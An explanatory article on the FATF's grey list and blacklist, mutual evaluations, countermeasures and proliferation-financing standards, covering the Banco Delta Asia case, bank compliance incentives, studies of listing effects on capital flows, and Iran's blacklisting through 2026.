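# FATF countermeasures and proliferation-financing standards as nonproliferation tools

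## What the FATF is and how its lists and standards work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets global standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Proliferation financing means raising, moving or providing funds for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery, though governments disagree about its exact scope. The FATF assesses countries against its standards and names those that fall short on two lists, commonly known as the grey list and the blacklist. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine banks or punish states. Iran and North Korea are on the blacklist, and banks in most of the world avoid them. Since the mid-2000s, governments have tried to use that avoidance to hinder the two countries' nuclear and missile programmes. More recently, some writers on AI policy have asked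 whether companies that rent out computing power could check their customers the way banks do.

### Members, standards and national law

The G7 founded the FATF in 1989. Its members are 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Most other countries belong to a similar regional body, such as MONEYVAL in Europe, GIABA in West Africa or MENAFATF in the Middle East and North Africa, and accept the same standards and inspections as FATF members. *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026* (FATF, 2026) puts the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions. Only the FATF's plenary, a meeting of its members held every February, June and October, can list a country.

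The standards are 40 Recommendations. The FATF adopted the current set on 16 February 2012 and last amended it in June 2026. *The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012) describes them as an international standard "which countries should implement through measures adapted to their particular circumstances". Parliaments do not ratify the Recommendations, and a state that ignores one does not breach a treaty. A Recommendation binds a bank only after the bank's government writes it into law, and governments do this in different ways.

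Britain had the most automatic arrangement. According to HM Treasury, as of February 2026, regulation 33 of the British money-laundering rules defined a high-risk country as any country on either FATF list, with the lists taken "as they have effect from time to time". A change to either list on the last day of a plenary therefore changed the duties of every British bank without a vote in Parliament. Japan instead names Iran and North Korea in an order under its own anti-laundering act, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, tells American institutions that they should consider the FATF's stance when they review their obligations, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

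The British rule required enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks than usual on a customer or payment, for countries on the grey list as well as the blacklist. *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, notes that the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence when it grey-lists a country, and that banks should not respond to a grey-listing by cutting off whole classes of customers. National law can thus attach a legal duty to grey-listing that the FATF did not ask for. Banks often go further than their law requires because they fear American penalties and losing access to the dollar.

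### How a mutual evaluation works

The FATF calls its inspections mutual evaluations because the inspectors are mostly officials from other member countries. Under the *Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG* (FATF, 2024), a country can expect an evaluation every five to eleven years. The team usually has five or six experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. It grades the country on whether the right laws exist (technical compliance) and whether they work (effectiveness).

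The team starts with a desk review of the country's laws. Seven months before the visit, the country submits its answers on every Recommendation where its law or the standard has changed. Around the same time, other members report on how well the country has cooperated with them. The team compares the law with each criterion and rates every Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Only measures in force by the end of the visit count, so the team gives no credit for a bill still before parliament.

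The assessment team spends most of its visit on effectiveness. About four months beforehand, the country sends statistics, case studies and other evidence on eleven "immediate outcomes", the results a working system should produce. The team then spends 13 to 16 working days in the country, including nine or ten in meetings with ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. It can meet the firms without officials present if it suspects they would otherwise hold back. It rates effectiveness on each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low.

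At least 29 weeks pass between the end of the visit and the plenary debate. The country comments on two drafts, three outside reviewers check the second, and the remaining disputes go to a face-to-face meeting. The plenary then spends three or four hours on the report, working from a list of key issues, usually five. It changes the draft only by consensus, so a country unhappy with a rating has to persuade everyone else. This gives some protection against delegates trading favors, though they all represent countries that face evaluations of their own.

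With the report, the country receives a roadmap of key recommended actions to complete within three years, normally no more than two or three for each outcome. The roadmaps are part of a round of evaluations that began in 2024. The FATF gives more weight to results in this round than it did before, according to *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 11-13 February 2026* (FATF, 2026).

### From poor ratings to the blacklist

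A bad enough report sends the country to the International Co-operation Review Group, the committee that runs the listing process. The FATF procedures of 2024 make the referral if the country meets any one of four tests:

- 15 or more Recommendations with a rating of partially compliant or non-compliant;
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations;
- nine or more of the eleven outcomes at low or moderate, with at least two at low;
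- six or more outcomes at low.

The six core Recommendations cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorist assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. They do not include Recommendation 7, on freezing the assets of those the UN Security Council has named over weapons of mass destruction. Failing Recommendation 7 outright would count as only one of the fifteen. The automatic route to review therefore centres on money laundering and terrorist financing, though a member can still nominate a country because of a proliferation-financing threat.

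The group concentrates on countries whose weaknesses could affect other countries, so it gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. The rest wait in a pool without active review. FATF's web page *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the older thresholds of 20 poor ratings and $5 billion in financial assets. The newer thresholds make it easier for a country to fail but leave more small financial systems out of active review.

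A country under active review gets an observation period of 12 months, or normally two years if it is one of the least developed countries. If serious gaps remain, the review group agrees a new action plan with the country and asks for a commitment to reform from the top of its government. The FATF publishes the country's name on the grey list only after the government commits and the plenary adopts the plan.

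The blacklist is for countries that refuse to commit to an action plan, or that commit and then fall behind. From about a year after the commitment, the review group can find that a country has made insufficient progress, for instance because most of its actions are overdue. The FATF then issues a separate public statement in which it asks banks everywhere to apply enhanced due diligence. If the country still does not complete its plan, the FATF may call for countermeasures, which are restrictions on dealing with the country. Each of these statements needs consensus in the plenary. Without it, the country's status does not change, so one determined objector can hold up a listing.

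To leave the grey list, a country completes its plan and hosts a team of at least five people, normally for two days, who check that the reforms are real and likely to last. Bulgaria took three years to get off the list after making its commitment in October 2023. The FATF approved a visit in June 2026, according to that month's grey list, and removed Bulgaria in October 2026 along with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which cut the list from 22 countries to 18.

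By October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 had reformed and left the process, according to FATF figures repeated in *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. This is decent evidence that listing changes laws, though some of those governments might have reformed anyway. It is weak evidence that listing affects weapons programs, because most of the 85 could get off the list by passing statutes and prosecuting launderers, and the FATF asked few of them to give up anything they thought their survival depended on.

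### Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures

The FATF's power to make these demands comes from Recommendation 19. Countries must require their banks to apply enhanced due diligence to customers and transactions from a country when the FATF calls for it. They must also be able to impose countermeasures, both when the FATF calls for them and on their own initiative. An interpretive note gives examples of countermeasures, which the plenary draws on when it writes a statement about a particular country.

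Under enhanced due diligence, a bank can still choose to do the business, but it must look more closely at who is paying whom and why. Countermeasures remove some or all of that choice. In its June 2026 blacklist statement, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), FATF asks countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and subsidiaries, and limit business with North Korean persons. Its measures for Iran are less strict. It asks countries to stop Iranian banks and virtual asset service providers (cryptocurrency exchanges and similar businesses) from opening offices in their territory, and to stop their own from opening offices in Iran. Countries should also forbid new correspondent relationships but need only review existing ones, and should limit other transactions "on a risk basis".

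Myanmar, the third country on the blacklist, faces only enhanced due diligence. It promised reforms in February 2020, a year before the military coup. Its action plan expired in September 2021, and the FATF blacklisted it in October 2022, with most items still unfinished. Banks must monitor business with Myanmar more closely, in proportion to the risk, to spot unusual transactions. In the blacklist entry, the FATF does not ask foreign banks to close Burmese banks' accounts, and it tells countries not to disrupt or discourage humanitarian aid, legitimate charitable work or remittances.

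The FATF has warned Myanmar at four plenaries in a row that it would consider countermeasures if it saw no further progress. The first warning, in October 2025, set a deadline of February 2026, according to *FATF Public Statements* (2025) from Malta's financial intelligence unit, the FIAU. The deadline had moved to June by the time Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) circulated the warning in May. The June statement moved it to October, and the October plenary moved it to February 2027, as 蕃新聞 reported. The FATF credited Myanmar in June with more seizures of criminal proceeds and better use of financial intelligence, so the repeated warnings are not simply empty threats. It's hard to tell from outside how far the extensions reflect patience or reluctance to act.

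Politics may also influence the lists. *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cited a senior Japanese official and another source who said Tokyo wanted Myanmar off the list to make business there easier. Japan has since denied seeking the removal, the Burmese broadcaster DVB reported in November 2026.

### Correspondent accounts and a worked payment

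The harshest of these measures concern correspondent accounts. A bank can move money only between accounts on its own books or through an account it holds at another bank. To pay in a currency or country where it has no presence, it keeps an account at a bank that does, called a correspondent. Little besides messages crosses the border, because each bank in the chain makes the payment by lowering one balance and raising another.

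Suppose an importer in a listed state owes a supplier in Malaysia $200,000 for industrial pumps. The importer's bank has no account in the United States. It keeps its dollars at a bank in the Gulf, which keeps its own dollars at a bank in New York. This is an ordinary route for a dollar payment.

1. The importer's bank debits the importer in local currency and sends a payment order to the Gulf bank. It could refuse, but it answers to the listed state's government and probably won't.
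2. The Gulf bank takes $200,000 off the balance that the importer's bank holds with it, and orders its New York correspondent to pay. It can question the order, reject it, or close the account for good.
3. The New York correspondent debits the Gulf bank and pays a second New York bank, where the supplier's bank keeps its dollars. It has no relationship with the importer's bank, but the order should carry the payer's name and location. It can reject the payment, and it can also threaten to drop the Gulf bank as a customer.
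4. The second New York bank sees the same order. It can send the money back or credit the supplier's bank in Malaysia.
5. The Malaysian bank knows the supplier. It can ask for the invoice and shipping papers before it releases the money, or return the payment.

Any one of the five can stop the payment by refusing it, and four of them are outside the listed state. If that state is Myanmar, the payment can go through after more questions, more paperwork and probably higher fees. If it is North Korea and the Gulf state has done what the FATF asks, the payment fails at step 2 because there is no account to debit. An Iranian importer's bank would need an old account that had been kept open after a review. American sanctions would normally stop a dollar payment involving Iran or North Korea in New York anyway, so a blocked payment is not by itself evidence that the FATF listing caused the block.

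All of this depends on the banks knowing where the payer is. If the importer sets up a front company in the Gulf and pays from there, the Gulf bank sees a local customer and the payment order doesn't mention the listed state. The FATF warns that North Korea often uses front companies, shell companies and opaque ownership structures. HM Treasury explains that, under British law, a company counts as established in a high-risk country if it is incorporated there or has its principal place of business or principal regulator there. A shell company incorporated elsewhere, with a plausible office, may therefore escape the automatic check, although banks must still look harder at any customer they judge to be high-risk. Incomplete payment orders cause a similar problem at steps 3 and 4. One unfinished item in Iran's action plan is to make its financial institutions verify that wire transfers include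 full details of payer and payee.

### The FATF and the Security Council

The UN Security Council has the legal authority that the FATF lacks. Its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member state, so governments must comply when it orders a freeze on a named company's assets. But governments have to pass the laws and supervise the banks themselves, and the Council has no inspectorate that visits countries and grades how well they do it.

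Under the FATF's Recommendation 7, countries should freeze without delay the assets of those the UN Security Council designates over weapons of mass destruction. The FATF doesn't add names to the Council's sanctions lists, but it rates countries on whether they enforce the freezes. Failure to enforce them adds to the poor ratings that can lead to a review. The FATF also keeps its own lists of countries, and it can call for countermeasures against a country's whole banking system because of weak laws, without a Council resolution.

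Proliferation financing was a late addition to this work:

- In 2008 the FATF's members widened its mandate to take in proliferation financing.
- In February 2012 the FATF adopted the current Recommendations, with Recommendation 7 among them.
- In October 2020 it amended Recommendation 1, so that countries and private firms must assess and reduce the risk that someone breaches or evades the sanctions in Recommendation 7. It also amended Recommendation 2, to bring proliferation financing into the coordination between a country's own agencies.

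## How banks came to enforce sanctions, from Banco Delta Asia onward

Three years before the FATF took on proliferation financing, the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau. Banks in several other countries responded by dropping North Korean customers, although no law required them to. Much of what governments later tried against Iran and North Korea relied on banks reacting the same way.

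### The finding against Banco Delta Asia

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth-smallest commercial bank in Macau, a Chinese territory. It had about 340 employees, eight branches and $35 million in equity, according to FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2005). It held correspondent accounts in the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere in Asia.

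On 15 September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia a "primary money laundering concern" under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 311 lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank, a whole country, a type of account or a class of transactions if it has reasonable grounds and has consulted the State Department and the Attorney General. It doesn't need a conviction, and if the bank goes to court, the government can show classified evidence to the judge alone. The Treasury can then impose any of five special measures on American banks. Four require them to keep records or collect information. The fifth bans or limits correspondent accounts, which can cut a foreign bank off from the dollar.

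FinCEN alleged that Banco Delta Asia had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, charging a fee for access to the banking system with little oversight. It also alleged that senior staff had accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars and agreed to put the notes into circulation. In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*, Under Secretary Stuart Levey called the bank a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government. FinCEN attributed many of the details to unnamed sources, so outsiders could not check them. The case was formally about money laundering, and FinCEN's allegations covered drugs, counterfeiting and smuggling but did not mention nuclear weapons or missiles.

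The finding did not forbid anyone to do business with the bank. FinCEN only proposed a ban on correspondent accounts in September 2005, and it took 18 months to make the ban final. In the meantime it hoped that publicity would help, by bringing the alleged crimes "to the attention of the international financial community". Foreign regulators helped by alerting their own banks. The day after the proposal, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005) advised all the banks it supervised to consider reporting any relationship with Banco Delta Asia. In December the Superintendency of Banks of Panama's *Circular No. 063-2005* (2005) told Panama's banks to handle any dealings with Banco Delta Asia under a specified rule.

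### The run and the frozen accounts

Depositors in Macau withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within roughly a week, before the rule was final. Macau's government put its own managers in charge to stop the bank from collapsing. It also froze about 50 accounts in Macau with North Korean links, which held roughly $25 million. People often wrongly describe this as money the United States froze.

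Treasury officials then toured foreign capitals to warn bankers about North Korean customers. By autumn 2006, the Treasury said that about two dozen financial institutions had reduced or ended their North Korean business. Most of them had no legal duty to do so. The UN Security Council did not order its first asset freeze against North Korea until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and the FATF did not call for countermeasures until 2011. But North Korean accounts brought in little money, and bankers in Asia had just watched a competitor nearly fail because of such accounts.

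The loss of banking services mattered more to North Korea than one would expect from the $25 million frozen. Its diplomats stayed away from the six-party talks on its nuclear program for over a year and made the release of the accounts a condition for progress. They may have exaggerated the harm as a bargaining tactic, but given how much effort they put into recovering the money, it is hard to believe they were indifferent.

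### The difficulty of returning the money

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor within 60 days, and the United States promised to settle the bank issue within 30. On 14 March the Treasury finalized the ban on correspondent accounts. Five days later the US government decided to release the $25 million, according to *U.S. Treasury Finalizes Rule Cutting Off Banco Delta Asia* (Zagaris, 2007). The money was to go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing.

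The Bank of China refused to take the money. American diplomats spent the next three months looking for another bank, and the April deadline for shutting down the reactor passed. Wachovia, an American bank, considered helping but did not carry out the transfer. In June the Macau authorities sent the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which passed it to Russia's central bank. The Russian central bank then sent it to a North Korean account at a small commercial bank in the Russian Far East. North Korea shut down the reactor in July.

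The US government had frightened banks within days, and months later it still could not reassure them. A bank that took the money would have earned a small fee and had to trust that no future official or prosecutor would hold the transfer against it. Central banks don't face that risk in the same way, which is probably why the solution needed two of them. The difficulty of reassuring banks is a serious drawback for a government that wants to use financial pressure in negotiations, because it has to be able to lift the pressure when the other side makes a concession.

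By the time of the final rule, Macau had passed a new anti-laundering law and set up its first financial intelligence unit, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*. The Treasury offered to reconsider the rule if responsible owners and managers took long-term control of the bank. The bank's owner, Stanley Au, petitioned for repeal and cited nearly 19 months of efforts to meet the Treasury's concerns, but FinCEN did not repeal the rule and withdraw the underlying finding until August 2020. Even then, it said it would reassess whether the bank was still a concern, according to the notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia* (2020).

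### What a missed violation costs

Large banks learned from later settlements that they could be punished too. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay the US authorities $1.9 billion. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American bank, and the group had also processed payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions, mainly for Sudanese customers but also for Iranian and Cuban ones. It paid $8.9 billion and lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payments for a year. Standard Chartered paid $667 million in 2012 and another $1.1 billion to American and British authorities in 2019. All three banks are based in Europe, but they fell under American law largely because the payments went through New York.

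Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, cite an estimate that companies caught in financial misconduct lose over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through fines. They describe a bank as weighing what it spends on checking a customer against the expected penalty, which falls as checking increases, and looking for the amount of checking that minimizes the total cost. When a regulator or the FATF signals that a country is risky, the expected penalty rises at every level of checking. The bank then has to spend more on the same customer, and some customers are no longer worth keeping.

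Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a small trading company's account earns a bank $1,500 a year, and ordinary checks cost $300. A missed violation would cost $10 million in fines, legal fees and a review of old payments. If *p* is the chance of that happening in a given year, the account is worth keeping only if

1,500 − 300 > *p* × 10,000,000

So *p* must be below about 1 in 8,300. If the bank puts the risk at 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty is $500, and the account still makes $700 a year after subtracting it.

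Then the FATF lists the company's home country, and the bank introduces closer checks that raise the cost from $300 to $1,300. Even if these checks keep the risk at 1 in 20,000, the account now loses $300 a year. To break even, the bank would need to believe that the risk was below 1 in 50,000, and nobody can estimate the risk of a single small customer that precisely. The bank could raise its fees, but closing the account is simpler. The customer is usually innocent and suffers most of the harm.

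In this example, the extra checks do more damage than the fear of a fine. Real figures support this conclusion. Collin and colleagues report that a British bank told researchers enhanced due diligence could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. At those prices, many small foreign banks would be unprofitable customers even with no risk of a penalty.

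The incentives are even more lopsided for the compliance officer who makes the decision. If the officer approves a customer, a prosecutor may read the signed file years later, whereas refusing a good customer loses the sales department some revenue and probably has no further consequences for the officer.

### The daily work of a compliance unit

Most of the work is routine, and much of it is automated. When a company opens an account, the bank records who owns and controls the company, what it does, and what sort of payments it expects to make. Software turns the answers into a risk score. The customer's country is a primary input, according to Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. A high score usually means a senior manager must approve the account and staff review it more often.

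The bank also screens names, using software to compare customers and the parties to each cross-border payment with sanctions lists from the United States, the UN, the EU and others. Because names can be spelled several ways, the software has to flag near matches, most of which are false. If a payment to a man with a common Korean name triggers an alert, an analyst holds the payment, and the customer may notice only that it is late. The analyst compares the man's date of birth, address and passport number with the entry on the list, releases the payment if the details clearly differ, and otherwise passes it to a more senior colleague.

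Banks use a separate system to find unusual patterns in completed payments. At Banco Delta Asia, the U.S. Treasury pointed to repeated transfers of large round sums, payments that hid who had sent them, and couriers who regularly carried large amounts of cash. When software flags something similar, an analyst either closes the alert with a written explanation or opens an investigation. If the bank still suspects a crime, it sends a suspicious-transaction report to the national financial intelligence unit. American banks normally have 30 days to file, and they are not allowed to tell the customer.

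Every alert, and every failure to deal with one, leaves a record. A US Senate investigation in 2012 found a backlog of more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts at HSBC's American bank. A compliance unit can avoid a backlog by hiring analysts or by dropping the customers who set off the most alerts.

### Do FATF listings move money?

In this system, a FATF listing changes a country's risk score. Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that this can be enough to make governments change their laws. Banks and investors pull back from a listed country, businesses there find foreign payments slower and more expensive, and the local banking industry presses the government to do what the FATF wants. She calls this process "unofficial market enforcement". As evidence, she notes that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist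 financing in 2009, just before the current lists began, and more than 100 had them about six years later.

Morse tested the financial part of the argument with quarterly data on cross-border bank liabilities, her measure of international banks' lending to a country. She compared each country with itself from 2010 to 2015, controlling for inflation, growth, debt and other economic conditions. Listing was associated with a fall of about 15 percent. Her case studies are less clear-cut. Lending to the Philippines barely changed after the first grey-listing, then dropped sharply when the FATF threatened a harsher listing. Lending to Turkey declined over a long period, but the FATF was also threatening to suspend Turkey's membership.

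Morse's 15 percent estimate has not held up well. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, repeated the analysis and found that it covered only 10 of the 47 countries listed in those years. The statistical software had dropped every observation with a missing value for any control variable, which cut the data from 3,288 observations to 656. When they removed the controls, the fall was still there for the same 10 countries, but it was no longer statistically significant across all 47. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. This is a strong objection, though the full-sample test is itself weakened by leaving out the economic controls.

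The two researchers later extended their data to 2020, used a newer method for countries listed at different times, and also examined foreign direct investment and World Bank aid. They again found no systematic effect, but the estimates were very imprecise. For bank liabilities, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one Morse found.

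The best-known estimate is much larger. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was put on the grey list, with a confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows, such as bank loans, each fell by around 3 percent of GDP. The study used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the grey list.

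The main difficulty is that countries tend to join the list when they have other problems. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso, which works as follows:

1. Lasso, a kind of regression that penalizes complexity, picks out the variables that best predict capital inflows and discards the rest.
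2. A second lasso picks out the variables that best predict grey-listing.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of grey-listing while controlling for every variable that either lasso picked.

The second step is meant to catch variables that affect inflows only slightly but strongly affect a country's chance of being listed, because omitting them could bias the result. The method cannot correct for unmeasured factors, such as a banking scandal that scares investors and attracts the FATF's attention.

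The 7.6 percent figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so it's equivalent to roughly 2 percent of a year's GDP for each quarter that it lasts. It covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, and shrinks to 4.8 percent if the window is one quarter on either side. In a simpler analysis of the same data, Kida and Paetzold found that inflows recovered soon after the initial drop. Because grey-listing accounts for only 0.7 percent of the observations, they also tried resampling the data and got estimates between 6.3 and 7.5 percent, but resampling does not add real listings.

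*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect. It covered 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed, and used similar machine-learning methods. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui also tested for a sudden change at the date of publication, which should separate the effect of the list from problems investors already knew about, and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back. They suggest that banks are slow to rebuild correspondent relationships after ending them.

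Payment records also suggest that grey-listing has a modest effect. Collin and colleagues used monthly data for 2004 to 2014 from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. They found that a newly grey-listed country received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from the rest of the world, while the number it sent did not consistently change. They found little sign of an effect on trade.

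Stricter standards may also attract some investors. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) studied FATF evaluations instead of listings. It found that the reforms around those evaluations reduced trade between countries by 4 percent but raised foreign direct investment by 8 percent.

Grey-listing probably does usually reduce the money coming into a country by a small but noticeable amount. The IMF estimate is probably too high for a typical listing, but its critics have not shown that the effect is zero. This evidence is of little use for judging countermeasures, because only Iran and North Korea have faced them, and the study that extended the data to 2020 left both out.

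### The FATF's lists or American penalties?

Banco Delta Asia shows that American pressure can work without the FATF. The FATF was not calling on banks to avoid North Korea in 2005, but they stopped doing business with it anyway. The penalties are further evidence, because the largest ones were for breaking American law. A bank that ignores the FATF's lists risks action only from its own regulator or an American one.

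The grey-list results are harder to explain by American sanctions alone. Greece, Turkey and the Philippines were all on the list after 2010, and all are American treaty allies that were under no US embargo at the time. If payments to countries like these fall after a listing, the listing must have some effect of its own. Lagarda and Verastegui found a sudden drop in payments at the date of publication, which also suggests that banks react to the announcement itself. They argue that many banks sort countries into risk categories by computer and update the categories when the FATF publishes its statement.

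Case-Ruchala and Nance heard a different account in their industry interviews. Banks buy detailed information on individual customers and screen against dozens or even hundreds of lists, and the companies that supply the data said the FATF's lists carried little special weight. Both accounts may be true of different banks. A large bank can afford to investigate a customer in a grey-listed country, while a small one may just follow the country score.

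Collin and colleagues come closest to testing directly whether fear of regulators causes the fall in payments. If it does, the fall should be largest for payments from countries that enforce their rules strictly. They found no such pattern, and in some results the fall was larger for payments from countries with weak rules. This is evidence against a simple explanation based on penalties, but it isn't decisive. A bank in a country with weak rules may still depend on one correspondent bank in New York, and may fear losing that account more than a large European bank would. A better test would compare payments to a newly listed country in dollars with those in other currencies, because the United States has much more control over the dollar.

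For most grey-listed countries, the FATF probably has a modest influence of its own, because its lists give banks a simple reason to scrutinize a country more closely. American penalties probably matter far more for Iran and North Korea, because a bank that helps either country risks losing access to the dollar whether or not the FATF renews its call for countermeasures.

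## Iran on the FATF blacklist, 2008 to 2026

The FATF first warned banks about Iran in October 2007, and it has asked countries to treat Iranian business with special caution ever since. It moved from general advice to countermeasures in 2009, suspended them in 2016 when Iran agreed to reform, and restored them in full in February 2020. In 2025 Iran joined two treaties, as the FATF had asked for years, but attached conditions that the FATF would not accept. In October 2026 Iran was still on the blacklist, with six items of its action plan unfinished.

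### From a warning to countermeasures

In its first statement, which was three paragraphs long, the FATF (2007) described Iran's lack of a comprehensive system against money laundering and terrorist financing as a significant vulnerability in the international financial system. It cited gaps the IMF had identified in a 2006 review and said its members were advising their banks to take the risk into account. In February 2008 it urged all other countries to give their banks the same advice, and the U.S. Treasury (2008) praised this call the same day.

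By October 2008 the FATF had issued four warnings about Iran in a year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Responds to FATF's Call for Strengthened Measures Against Iran* (2008). In the fourth, the FATF (2008) said Iran had taken first steps against money laundering but had made no matching effort against terrorist financing. It asked countries to strengthen their defenses against that risk.

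On 25 February 2009, the FATF urged Iran to make terrorist financing a crime and require its banks to report suspicious transactions, and asked other countries for "effective counter-measures" (FATF 2009). It left most of the details to those countries, and each FATF member chose its own countermeasures, as the Belfer Center at Harvard later pointed out. It did ask them to watch for correspondent accounts that helped Iranian banks get around the restrictions, and to consider the risk when an Iranian bank asked to open a branch. The United States already banned almost all business with Iran, so the call changed little there.

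The FATF treated Iran more severely than Turkmenistan, which the same statement also covered. Turkmenistan had not yet adopted any law against money laundering, but the FATF only told banks to be careful with it, so weak laws alone don't explain the severity toward Iran. The FATF's stated reason for the difference was terrorist financing. Six years later, in its *Public Statement on Iran* (2015), it was still "particularly and exceptionally concerned" about that.

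### The action plan and its deadlines

In January 2016 the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers took effect, and the UN, the EU and the United States lifted many of their nuclear-related sanctions. Five months later Iran agreed on an action plan with the FATF. In its *Public Statement* (2016) of 24 June, the FATF suspended countermeasures for twelve months but kept Iran on the list and still asked banks to apply enhanced due diligence.

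FATF therefore suspended countermeasures in return for Iran's promise to carry out the plan, before Iran had done so. The timing suited European governments, which had just agreed to let business with Iran resume. The Belfer Center noted that this agreement made countermeasures impractical for them.

The FATF extended the suspension in June 2017, citing Iran's political commitment and "relevant steps". Iran set up a system for declaring cash at the border in November 2017, but the plan expired in January 2018 with much of it unfinished. Iran passed some of the remaining laws later, amending its act on terrorist financing in August 2018 and its anti-laundering act in January 2019.

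The main obstacle was joining two UN treaties, the Palermo Convention against organized crime and the Terrorist Financing Convention. Iran's parliament passed bills to join both, but the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that can block legislation, objected. The bills then went to the Expediency Council, which settles disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council, and stayed there for years. The FATF did not count the votes in parliament as progress.

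It did not restore countermeasures all at once. In its *Public Statement* (2019) of February, it gave Iran until June to enact the remaining laws, and then tightened its demands in three steps:

- In June 2019 it asked countries to inspect the branches and subsidiaries of Iranian banks more closely.
- In October 2019 it asked for more reporting of financial transactions, and for stricter external audits of financial groups with branches or subsidiaries in Iran.
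- On 21 February 2020 it fully lifted the suspension and called for "effective counter-measures", because Iran had still not enacted the two conventions.

Iran remained on the FATF's public list throughout the suspension of countermeasures, and in 2020 the FATF made its call for action against Iran more severe. News reports often incorrectly describe this change as the blacklisting of Iran.

The FATF's *Public Statement* (October 2019) listed seven unfinished items. By February 2020, the FATF had dropped one, a request to clarify that banks must report attempted as well as completed transactions linked to terrorist financing. It has repeated the other six since then, with small changes to the wording on the conventions.

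### The conventions and Iran's conditions

The Palermo Convention requires countries to outlaw organized crime, money laundering and corruption, and to help each other investigate them. The Terrorist Financing Convention requires them to punish anyone who knowingly funds attacks meant to kill civilians, and it rules out political, ideological or religious justifications. Both treaties bar governments from citing bank secrecy to refuse help with a foreign investigation.

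The stalemate ended in 2025, when the Expediency Council approved the Palermo Convention in May and the Terrorist Financing Convention in October, both with conditions. In between, the FATF invited Iran to direct talks in Madrid, the first in six years, according to the Middle East Forum's *Will Iran Get off the Financial Action Task Force's Blacklist in 2025?* On 21 October, the day before the FATF's plenary, President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered ministries, the judiciary and the central bank to implement the Terrorist Financing Convention.

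According to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, Iran set conditions on that convention. It would act "within the framework of the constitution", and Iranian law would take precedence over the convention where they conflicted. Parliament could therefore cancel any duty in the treaty by passing an ordinary statute, or by keeping one it already has, so other governments can't tell which duties Iran has accepted.

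Other states besides Iran have wanted to protect armed groups that they regard as resistance movements. When Egypt, Jordan and Syria joined the Terrorist Financing Convention, they all declared that resistance to foreign occupation was not terrorism, and several Western governments objected. None of the three is on the blacklist, which gives Iran some grounds to complain of unequal treatment. But Iran's condition is much broader than their declarations, and its government openly supports such armed groups.

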